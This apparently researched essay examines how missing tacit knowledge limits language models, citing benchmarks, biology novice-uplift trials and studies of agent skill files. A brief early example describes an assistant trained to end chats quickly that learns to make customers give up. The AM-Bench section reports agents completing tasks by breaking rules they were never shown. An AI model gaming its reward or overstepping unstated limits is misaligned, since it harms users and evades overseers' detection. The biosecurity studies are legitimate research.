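This kind of learning depends on a quick, reliable check. If each check takes a second, one computer can test a million attempts in under 12 days, and a thousand computers can do so in about 17 minutes. If each attempt is a week-long run of a fermentation tank, one tank would need more than 19,000 years for a million attempts. A simulated tank would be much faster, but the program would also learn the simulation's errors.

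An unreliable check is a problem even when it takes almost no effort to run, because training reinforces any behavior that passes. If a company trained a support assistant only to end chats quickly, the assistant might learn to solve problems faster, or it might learn to make customers give up. Similarly, code that passes a set of tests can fail in a situation no one thought to test.

Nursing, plumbing and growing crystals mostly lack the good ways to check an attempt that mathematics and much of programming have, because results come slowly, attempts cost money or put someone at risk, and people may disagree about whether a result is good. In these fields, a model has to learn mainly from whatever traces of their work practitioners leave, and those may be missing or biased.

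## What written records leave out and how this shows in models' decisions

Suppose a plumber discovers that when a certain boiler shows the code for a failed pump, the cause is usually a loose connector. Several things have to happen before a language model can learn this from the written record. He has to notice the pattern, perhaps after replacing three good pumps. He has to mention it, and someone has to write it down. The note has to survive, and a text message may be lost when he throws away his phone. The model's developer has to be able to obtain the note. Finally, more common text must not outweigh it, and in this case the manual and every website that copied the manual give the wrong cause.

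Know-how can drop out at any of these six steps, and the losses compound. For illustration, if 80 percent of it got through each step, only about 26 percent would get through all six. Nobody knows the real figures. People also leave out some kinds of know-how far more often than others, so a model can end up with a distorted picture as well as an incomplete one.

Access restrictions alone keep much of the written record from language models. Georgescu and Narayanamurti estimate in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* that about 35 percent of the roughly 170 million publications in the Dimensions database are free to read. Publishers' public deals with AI companies raise the available share to a little under half, not counting pirated copies. Lab notebooks, equipment logs and internal reports are even harder to find, and nobody knows how many exist.

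Other know-how never leaves the workplace. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, describes a chemical company that had just installed a central control room with data from across its plant. The company gained less control than expected, because experienced operators had been catching problems early by noticing new smells or changes in sound as they walked around. Shaw finds a similar gap in software, where the reasons for a design are often passed on only by word of mouth within the project. Several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture reported using AI to work out a program's design from its code. The tools mostly recovered the program's parts and how they depended on one another but mostly missed the ideas behind that structure, much as MYCIN's tetracycline rule had lost its rationale.

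### Too obvious to mention

People rarely write down what their readers already know. Reporting bias is the resulting mismatch between how common something is and how often it appears in text. For example, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) points out that "people murder" is a more likely phrase than "people breathe".

Kamath and colleagues measured the effect in the captions used to train models that handle images. Someone posting a photograph might write "at the game today!" without mentioning that it shows 37 people. The researchers estimated that only 0.1 percent of captions in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, actually described where one thing was in relation to another. By comparison, the word "black" appeared in 3.2 percent. Openly available models scored an average of 54 points below people on questions about position,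 number, time order and what was absent from a picture. Larger models and more captions did not close the gap, because people leave out the same things however many captions they write. But captioners who were instructed to give more detail mentioned numbers and positions two to three times as often.

The models in that study are fairly old, and captions are an extreme case because they are so short. In longer texts, a model can infer a lot of what writers leave unsaid, which is why language models can answer many of the questions that Cyc was built for. A newer problem is that a model may have common-sense knowledge and still not use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models everyday problems containing a distracting detail, often a number. In the title's example, a short distance can make walking seem sensible, but someone who walks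 arrives without the car. The distractions misled all the models to some extent. In many of the cases that Wu and colleagues probed further, the model produced the relevant fact once they removed the misleading framing. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing from the training data.

### Why failures go missing

People are less likely to write up failures than successes. Suppose laboratories try 100 times to grow a crystal by a new method, succeed 10 times, and write up 80 percent of the successes and 5 percent of the failures.

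| Outcome | Attempts | Share written up | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Failure | 90 | 5% | 4.5 |

Of the 12.5 reports, 8 describe a success. Someone who learned about the method only by reading would put its success rate at 64 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. Every report could be completely honest. In terms of odds:

odds of success in the record = true odds × (share of successes written up ÷ share of failures written up)

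The true odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio of the two shares is 16, so the odds in the record are 16 to 9. A reader who knew both shares could divide by 16 to recover the true odds. A language model can learn about publication bias from plenty of text, but to make this correction it would need the shares for this particular method, and nobody counts the unreported attempts. If laboratories wrote up 40 percent of their failures, the apparent success rate would fall to 18 percent.

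The missing reports would also have shown what goes wrong. In the early days of the TEA laser, people who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire from the capacitor to the electrode too long, and the laser failed. Visitors to a laboratory with a working laser saw the capacitor mounted upside down in a frame above the electrode. They copied this odd arrangement and could succeed without knowing why it mattered.

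There is good evidence that scientists report selectively. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a study of social science experiments in which strong results were 60 percentage points more likely than null results to be written up, and 40 points more likely to be published. The paper also proposes a "null result gap", the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true. For psychology the gap is about 0.56, because roughly 92 percent of published hypotheses are reported as successes while 36 percent of the studies in a large replication project held up.

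That number measures only how often published successes are wrong. In the crystal example it would be zero, since every published success happened. The two problems can occur together, but a journal could fix one without fixing the other. Replications can also fail for reasons other than a false hypothesis, and Chauhan presents the figures only as rough estimates.

It is less certain that models take over this optimism. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) offers as a hypothesis that models overestimate the chances of success, and proposes a direct test in which they would estimate those chances for 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from what was known at the start. The problem also depends on how people keep records. The software company whose support chats trained an assistant had records of both solved and unsolved cases, because its system saved them automatically.

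### What physicists tell one another

Scientists are often blunter in conversation than in print. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that experts decide what to take seriously largely through spoken discussion in small groups, which language models can't join. Knowing what to take seriously is a form of the collective tacit knowledge that Collins described earlier.

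Their main example comes from gravitational wave physics. Collins had sent a few physicists in the field a paper arguing that the standard detectors, in which laser light travels through a vacuum, could not detect the waves. The author was a physics professor, and one of the physicists conceded, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." None of them chose to study it further.

From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, Collins listed eight grounds for ignoring the paper. The physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, and had not seen this article or a similar one by him. The author had little record of scientific achievement. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of people who cited one another. Something about the style was off, and the paper looked like a typical cranky attack on relativity, an issue physicists had long since stopped debating.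 Collins added that a physicist's training directs attention to some questions and journals and away from others.

A model could check several of these criteria from written sources. Databases list publications and citations, and an obscure journal is rarely mentioned elsewhere. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria by reading, but doubt that physicists would trust a statistical measure over their own sense of what is relevant. They also point out that a model that dismissed everything unusual would dismiss every new idea. Physicists do sometimes consider a wild claim if they respect its author. But Collins and Thorne don't report giving the paper to any model, so although they have shown how physicists judged it, they haven't shown that a model would get it wrong.

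They expect models to do well where a consensus has had time to be published. When they asked a panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, all of them correctly said no, and several mentioned that the 1998 study behind the idea had been retracted.

Results in physics are similar. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.1 to answer 11 basic questions about gravitational waves and a physical constant. Two physicists marked the answers, and every mark was between 6 and 10 out of 10.

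Models did worse on a trick request. Collins and colleagues told several models that LIGO, the American gravitational wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10, and asked them to write it up for a journal. Only one or two objected that a neutron star can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None objected that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect. An insider would have spotted both problems, but the limit on neutron stars is in textbooks, so most of the models missed something in the written record. The request also presented the detection as fact and asked only for a write-up, which may have discouraged objections.

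### Old puzzles with new details

Collins and Thorne also tested models with variants of the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, which hide a car and two goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins the car two times in three, because the first pick is wrong that often.

In 2023, Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching. Later versions of ChatGPT got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had corrected the model by hand, not because its reasoning had improved. So in April 2025 they tried a new variant, in which survivors play the game after an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching to win the car. The ten people whose answers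 they counted all considered that a goat might now be worth more than the car, in which case the contestant should not switch.

Two problems weaken the comparison. Collins and Thorne discarded four of the 14 human replies, including a bare "yes" that matched the models' advice. The question also doesn't specify that the contestant wants a goat, so the models may simply have assumed the usual prize.

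In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested newer models on problems with definite answers. The models averaged 96 percent accuracy on 50 textbook probability exercises but 59 percent on 20 counterintuitive ones. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, got 84 percent of the counterintuitive ones right. When Avena and colleagues disguised famous puzzles, performance fell by more than 20 percent on average.

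In one variant, the contestant wants a particular sheep that a billionaire will pay a fortune for. The other doors hide an ordinary sheep and a car. The host avoids the car but can't tell the sheep apart, and happens to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant has already picked the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant has picked the car, the host would have revealed it only half the time. The contestant is therefore twice as likely to have the valuable sheep and should stay. Several models said to switch, which is the famous answer to the original puzzle, because the more common text outweighed the details of this case.

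These results support a modest version of Collins and Thorne's argument, but the two go too far in concluding that models fail whenever a question is new to the written record. Georgescu and Narayanamurti point out that language models have solved some of the famous problems compiled by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They treat mathematics as a special case because mathematicians document their work so well. Collins and Thorne make a similar exception for "hypernormal" sciences, where experts agree so fully on assumptions and methods that research consists of solving set puzzles.

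However, this exception could make the theory impossible to refute. Collins and Thorne write that fields where computers contribute new knowledge "must be close to being hypernormal domains", so a defender of the theory can explain any machine's success by calling its field hypernormal. Their example of a hypernormal science is molecular biology, where there is now some evidence about how well models choose experiments.

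### Twenty decisions from unpublished lab records

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics that models were unlikely to have seen in training. Each task gives an agent (a language model that can use tools such as files and programs) the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision. The agent analyzes the evidence or commits to a next step, and graders check its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

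The company behind it, Gamow Labs, sells this kind of data and invites AI developers to get in touch, so it benefits if models appear to have weaknesses that its data might fix. Its benchmark is easy to confuse with FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench* from 2024, which *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) describes as testing practical research skills mostly through multiple-choice questions.

GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 percent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 percent. The other three agents scored between 18 and 30 percent. Of the 406 criteria, 182 were not met by any agent. The agents did best on criteria that required identifying what something was, meeting 47 percent of them, but met only 21 percent of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

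Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing to evidence that GPT-6 Astra already had. GPT-6 Astra then got all five right. In one task, a compound that killed cells also set off a strong early signal, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the deaths. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. When told to rank first the experiment that could tell "a cause from a bystander", GPT-6 Astra met 15 of 20 criteria, up from 4.

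In another task, the agents compared two ways of preparing DNA, using charts of the fragment sizes each produced. All five preferred the chart with the longer typical fragment and overlooked a broad shoulder of uncut DNA. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the laboratory's choice after a hint to judge the whole distribution.

Gamow Labs concludes that the models had the knowledge but did not reliably recall it, which is probably right about the biology. But knowing which part of a chart to look at is also expertise, and whoever wrote the hints already knew the laboratory's answer. The soybean pathologists' rules had a similar weakness, since they usually included the right disease but often did not rank it first.

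There are other reasons for caution. Each agent attempted each task only once, and GPT-6 Astra had only one run with each hint. The developers reworked tasks that a model solved too easily, which lowers the scores. The announcement gives no scores for human biologists. A model that matches the laboratory's decision has not necessarily made the best one.

The low scores also don't show that unpublished records caused them. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which draws tasks from journal papers as well as lab notebooks, found that Claude Opus 5.5's most common decision error was accepting a mechanism without a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. A plausible explanation is that papers describe the experiments scientists ran but seldom the argument beforehand about which to run first.

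### The same task with less information

A cleaner test of missing context is to give a model the same task with and without that context. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *AM-Bench* with 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. They removed the goal, the context (for example, which data source to use) or the rules about what the agent was allowed to do. They ran each of five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs, including some with vague instructions.

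| Information given | Completed the task | Completed it within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 0% |

The result in the last row is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers supplied tools that broke the rules and then judged agents by rules the agents had never seen. It doesn't show that the agents were careless, but it does show why this kind of gap is hard for an overseer to detect. Agents that lack a local rule finish the work as often as agents that have it, so the overseer doesn't see the unfinished work that usually results when an agent lacks the goal.

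Office work shows a similar effect. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work. Graders judged the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in 47.6 percent of cases. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length on average, removing details such as where to find data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. These models are now more than a year old. The original tasks came with their context written out, and the benchmark excluded work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, so its high scores are little evidence of how well models do such work.

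Models can also fail for reasons other than missing context. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ways of giving two coding agents written background about a project, across 17 real tasks and 288 runs. None measurably changed how often the code was correct, though the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The agents failed because they couldn't implement the solution, not because they lacked facts that the file could have supplied.

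*PRAXIS* (2026) reaches a different diagnosis. A coding agent solved 19.1 percent of specialized tasks on its first attempt, and still did poorly when researchers gave it the existing code the solution needed. They attributed much of the remaining difficulty to tacit knowledge developers gain from working on a project for a long time. But an agent with weak programming skills would also fail when given the right code. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to supply the supposed tacit knowledge and see whether the agent then succeeded.

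### Do models notice what they lack?

A model that lacks information can ask for it, guess, or decline to answer. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models given an incomplete question often settle on one interpretation and answer confidently. When told to ask, they either asked for clarification on every question or asked something too vague to bring out the missing fact. Models also have difficulty limiting what they claim. In LabBench, agents met only 33 percent of the criteria that called for qualifying a claim.

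In AM-Bench, agents asked for clarification in about 9 to 11 percent of runs with incomplete or ambiguous information in three of the harnesses, and in 27 percent in the fourth. The harness, the software surrounding the model, evidently affects how often the model asks. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by substituting results from runs with full information. The success rate would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the rules were. An agent can more easily notice that it doesn't know what to produce than that an unmentioned rule exists.

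*LHAW* (2026), which removed information from long tasks, also concluded that agents lacked robust ways to recognize a gap and to judge whether a question was worth the interruption. Training can help with both. Li and colleagues reward a model for asking a clarifying question if the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely. They separately reward it for asking when the original question is ambiguous and answering when it isn't.

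This method needs examples in which someone who knows the correct answer has marked whether information is missing. A developer could use it to teach a model to ask whether a patient's family has noticed a change, because nurses know this matters and could supply the examples. Teaching a model to ask about something like the "blue widgets" would be much harder, because nobody outside the company would know to include them in the training data.

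## Hands-on laboratory work with help from a language model

A language model can't do laboratory work itself, but it can advise a person who does. If most of a technician's skill is written down, a beginner with a good model should soon be able to do much of a technician's work. But if much of that skill is somatic tacit knowledge, the kind people hold in their bodies, the beginner should keep failing however good the advice is. Researchers have tested this in biology laboratories, partly because governments want to know whether models could help someone misuse biology.

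### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates.

The researchers randomly divided the volunteers into two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using models, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions for reaching it. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

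Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that resembles the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and produce a virus that can't reproduce on its own. The success rates below are from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

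| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people finished the core sequence without models, and four finished it with them. The models seemed to help most with cell culture, where the difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 percent of those without, and this difference was statistically significant. That comparison is a little less trustworthy because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. The group with models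 succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

People with models got further even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models than of the other group completed each step except the last one of molecular cloning.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This makes sense for skills such as keeping cells uncontaminated or judging their health by eye, which a video can show. But both groups could watch YouTube, so the trial measured what a model adds for someone who already has demonstrations to copy.

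The cell culture result also suggests that people can learn some bench skills without a teacher. More than half of the internet group learned cell culture in eight weeks with no teacher and no model, although scientists usually learn it beside someone experienced and the researchers had expected novices to find it hard.

### Too few finishers

Too few people in either group finished for the trial to show that models were useless. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have been ahead.

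Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the language model group to complete the core sequence. Seventy-five people per group would have been enough to detect a difference of about that size. But the actual completion rates were far lower, and with so few successes, a difference between the groups was harder to detect. The researchers calculated that if models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73 percent.

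After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that participants with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is more likely than none. The gain of over 20 percentage points they had planned for looks very unlikely, at least with those models and users.

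### What forecasters expected

Before the results came in, a separate team, Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a median forecast of 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the group with models. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8 and 16 percent. The virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 percent.

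The virologists erred mostly by overestimating novices. They expected almost a third of complete beginners to finish using only the internet, but about one in fifteen did. The surgeons who left out half the steps of a familiar operation may have had the same trouble, because people who have done a job for years easily forget how much there is to learn. The virologists expected the models to raise the share of novices who finished by a third compared with the internet alone, while the superforecasters expected that share to double. Only 17 virologists took part, though, and the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

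Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The forecasters also expected only 7 percent of novices with models to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. That forecast is reasonable if novices were failing mainly because they lacked bench skill, which a better model wouldn't supply.

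### The same kind of help on a computer

Novices gained much more from models when the work stayed on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models were largely from the same generation as Active Site's. Access to them raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. (The paper's headline figure of 4.16 compares odds, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of the two percentages.)

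Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The experts had the internet but no models, and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to them.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On one test of molecular biology, the models alone scored 49 percent, novices using models scored 25 percent, and experts scored 33 percent. Evidently a model could often give a good answer, but the novice didn't ask for it properly or didn't believe it. A novice in a laboratory can lose the benefit of a model in the same way, before starting any physical work.

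In one long design problem, people with models did no better than people without them (53 versus 58 percent). Everyone had received the key published paper. Zhang and colleagues think this removed the models' usual advantage, because participants didn't have to search for the right source. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is only suggestive. If their explanation is right, much of what the models gave novices on the other tests was published knowledge that is hard for a beginner to find.

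Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier that expertise and tacit technical knowledge have posed to misuse. Their results support this for expertise applied at a keyboard. The study involved no hands-on work, and the researchers say that what would happen in a physical laboratory is still an open question.

Together, the two studies seem to show that models supply explicit knowledge and that novices then fail because they lack tacit knowledge. That interpretation was natural when both papers came out in February 2026, but it assumes that participants in the Active Site trial went to the bench with good advice.

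### What people took to the bench

Many of them didn't. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the research institute RAND went back to the trial's records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looks closely at the molecular cloning task, the only one in which the group with models did worse.

In the first stage of the task, participants had to work out which DNA pieces from a list would fit together into the target and choose a suitable method for joining them. Someone with the right information but no bench skill could do this entirely on a computer, and one would expect a language model to help with this kind of problem.

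Sixty people in the group with models requested materials, and 56 of them asked for the correct ones by the trial's original coding. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures appeared to have happened at the bench.

But many of those 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the participants' notebooks to see what each had used in the last attempt. Of the participants, 27 had used a wrong combination, and four others had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked.

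| | As first coded | After checking the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Failed with an unworkable plan | 4 | 31 |
| Failed with a workable plan | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable plan | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

The same 12 people succeeded, but the hands-on step now looks about half as hard, because 27 of the 44 failures that had seemed to come from poor bench skill involved plans that could not have worked no matter who carried them out.

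The conversations with the models help explain the bad plans, because the models often gave incorrect advice about this stage. Hong and colleagues had already noticed them giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. People with models submitted their first request sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to get it right. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. They also handle badly written questions, which a beginner is likely to ask, much better than the 2025 models did.

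The 41 percent is an upper estimate. People who chose a workable plan may have been more careful overall, so the other 31 might have done worse at the bench even with the right pieces. If none of the 31 could have succeeded, the success rate for all 60 would have been 20 percent, close to the rate as it first appeared. The notebooks also record only each person's final plan. Someone might have started with a good plan, failed through clumsiness, and switched to a bad one.

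Still, the correction could matter a good deal for estimating the effect of better models. If all 60 had received a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the group, or 32 percent, would have completed the task, compared with 18 percent in the internet group. Better advice would then have helped substantially, even with no improvement in manual skill. By itself, it would not have enabled many more people to complete the core sequence, since virus production was also hard.

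Some of the barrier remains. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed after as many attempts as time allowed. Wrong advice from models also can't explain why more than four-fifths of the internet group failed at the same task, since those people had no model. They may have had trouble planning the task, carrying it out, or both.

### What a failure can show

When a beginner fails at a laboratory task, the failure alone doesn't show whether they lacked hand skill or had the wrong information. In the Active Site trial, much of what looked like poor hand skill was the result of wrong information that a competent person could have corrected in a sentence.

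Bad advice can look like clumsiness in other ways too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. While designing the pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech. It frequently told volunteers to press the red button on machines that had no red button, and to an observer across the room they would have looked like beginners who couldn't operate the equipment.

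The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to a text-based model. On the first attempt, three of the five people with that model completed the three-day procedure, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Ten people are far too few to establish a difference, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck. Volunteers found the video and speech distracting and mostly read the text instead. The popularity of YouTube in the larger trial therefore doesn't mean that a model would help more just because it could talk or use a camera.

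Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing the one before. This lets researchers see where people fail, and to learn why, they could also change one thing at a time. They could give novices a plan that already works, so that any remaining failures come from carrying it out. They could also have an experienced technician follow the plans that novices got from a model. If the technician fails too, a lack of hand skill was not the main problem. The hints that Reilly and colleagues gave models in LabBench served a similar purpose by showing that a model could use evidence it had previously neglected.

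Successes need to be interpreted just as carefully, because a participant who kept cells alive with a model's help may have learned the movements from a video and used the model only to find out what to do next. The higher success rate in cell culture therefore doesn't show that the model taught any physical skill.

No comparable bench trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. The case for expecting larger gains rests on tests of the models' advice, but better advice may not improve a beginner's lab work. In an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, someone who helped run the Active Site trial points out that such a trial measures a model's ability together with people's ability to use it. For example, 40 percent of participants with models never uploaded a picture, though a model might have spotted a problem in one. Using the models more also didn't predict success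 at cell culture.

The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of concentrated work, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. The 7 percent forecast for a repeat in 2026 was made before the reanalysis, so it may be too low.

### Faster ideas and slower experiments

Most laboratories employ people who already know how to do the work. Models have helped these people think of experiments more than run them. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses.

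The researchers recruited scientists through online panels, so heavy users of AI may have been overrepresented. A longer queue also doesn't prove that bench skill is scarce, because even a laboratory full of experts has to wait for cells to grow and has a limited number of machines. Checking AI output takes time too, and 46 percent of the scientists who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of the savings on it.

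Robots are one way around the shortage of skilled hands. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, built with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 could test ideas and use the results to choose the next experiments. This reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. The model needed no skill with a pipette, and it could correct bad ideas by testing them, which a novice with eight weeks and a few attempts can seldom do. But this worked only because the experiments suited the equipment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

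Even with robots, someone has to interpret the results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory results. Everyday results include failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Many earlier tests used charts and pictures that scientists had selected for their papers, and scientists tend to select clear ones.

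## Writing practitioners' know-how down for models to use

Companies that want a model to work the way their staff do have started asking the staff how they work. Few people are now called knowledge engineers, but the practice of eliciting expertise from practitioners has returned. Employees write instruction files that an agent reads before starting a task, AI developers pay experts to write grading criteria, and some researchers have models interview experts.

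### What a skill file adds

A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of task. It contains a text file in ordinary language and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent gets a short description of each available skill and opens the ones that seem relevant. A plumber's skill might include, "If someone bled the radiator in the last month, look for a leak. Air that comes back that fast is getting in somewhere." The second sentence gives the reason for the first. An expert system's rule had no obvious place for a reason, which is how MYCIN's tetracycline rule came to be recorded without one. The plumber can also write the file without a programmer.

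*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such files help. It ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and office work, and a program checked each result. On average, the agents passed 33.9 percent of the tasks without skills and 50.5 percent with skills that people had written or chosen. Every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science (29 points) and much smaller in software engineering (12) and mathematics (10), which models have presumably read more about.

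Ordinary users should expect less. The researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and took their skills from the best quarter by quality. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, also objected that some skills fitted their tasks too closely. For a task about counting flooding days, three skills together almost spelled out the solution. Liu and colleagues therefore made the conditions gradually more realistic. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

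| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Skills chosen for the task, with an order to load them | 55.4% |
| The same skills, with the agent deciding whether to load them | 51.2% |
| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| Whatever the agent found among 34,000 skills, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| Whatever it found after the researchers removed the right ones | 38.4% |
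| None | 35.4% |

Two weaker models did slightly worse in the fifth condition than with no skills. A good file evidently helps a great deal when someone who knows the job chooses it, and choosing it is part of the expertise.

Some of the gains also come from published knowledge rather than undocumented expertise. In one SkillsBench task, agents had to find river stations at risk of flooding. They succeeded in 1.9 percent of attempts without a skill and 68.5 percent with one. As with the hints in LabBench, the skill mainly identified which published knowledge to apply, in this case the standard statistical method that American government hydrologists use.

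Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 percentage points. Some of these skill files prescribed a more elaborate procedure than the task needed. Similarly, one group that followed the equations for the TEA laser's electrodes aimed for more precision than it needed.

### Files that models write for themselves

Li and colleagues tested whether models could write their own skills, which would save a lot of work. They had an agent write a skill for each task and then gave the skill to a fresh copy of the agent. All three systems did worse than with no skill, by 8.1 to 11.5 points. *SoK* (2026) reports a loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, but the tasks and models have changed since then.

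Another problem, besides bad advice, was that the second agent never opened the file in most of the runs that the researchers examined for two of the systems. Agents that did use a file tended to trust it. One self-written skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimeters, and the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later accepted the millimeter reading as well. The tutoring guide that GPT-4o wrote in the study by Cho and colleagues worked better, but GPT-4o had 320 exchanges with experts' replies to learn from.

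Models also damage skills that people have written. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve them, without showing the models how the skills performed. The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 points after thirty.

To see what had gone missing, the researchers had each model write ten skills of its own on the same topic from a one-sentence description, then counted how many of the ten contained each item in the expert's file. After thirty rewrites, 84.2 percent of the items that appeared in all ten had survived, compared with 23.1 percent of those that appeared in none. The models were much more likely to remove an item if they would not have written it themselves.

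| Version of the skill | Average pass rate on SkillsBench |
|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% |
| Rewritten, with lost items restored that some self-written skill contained | 30.1% |
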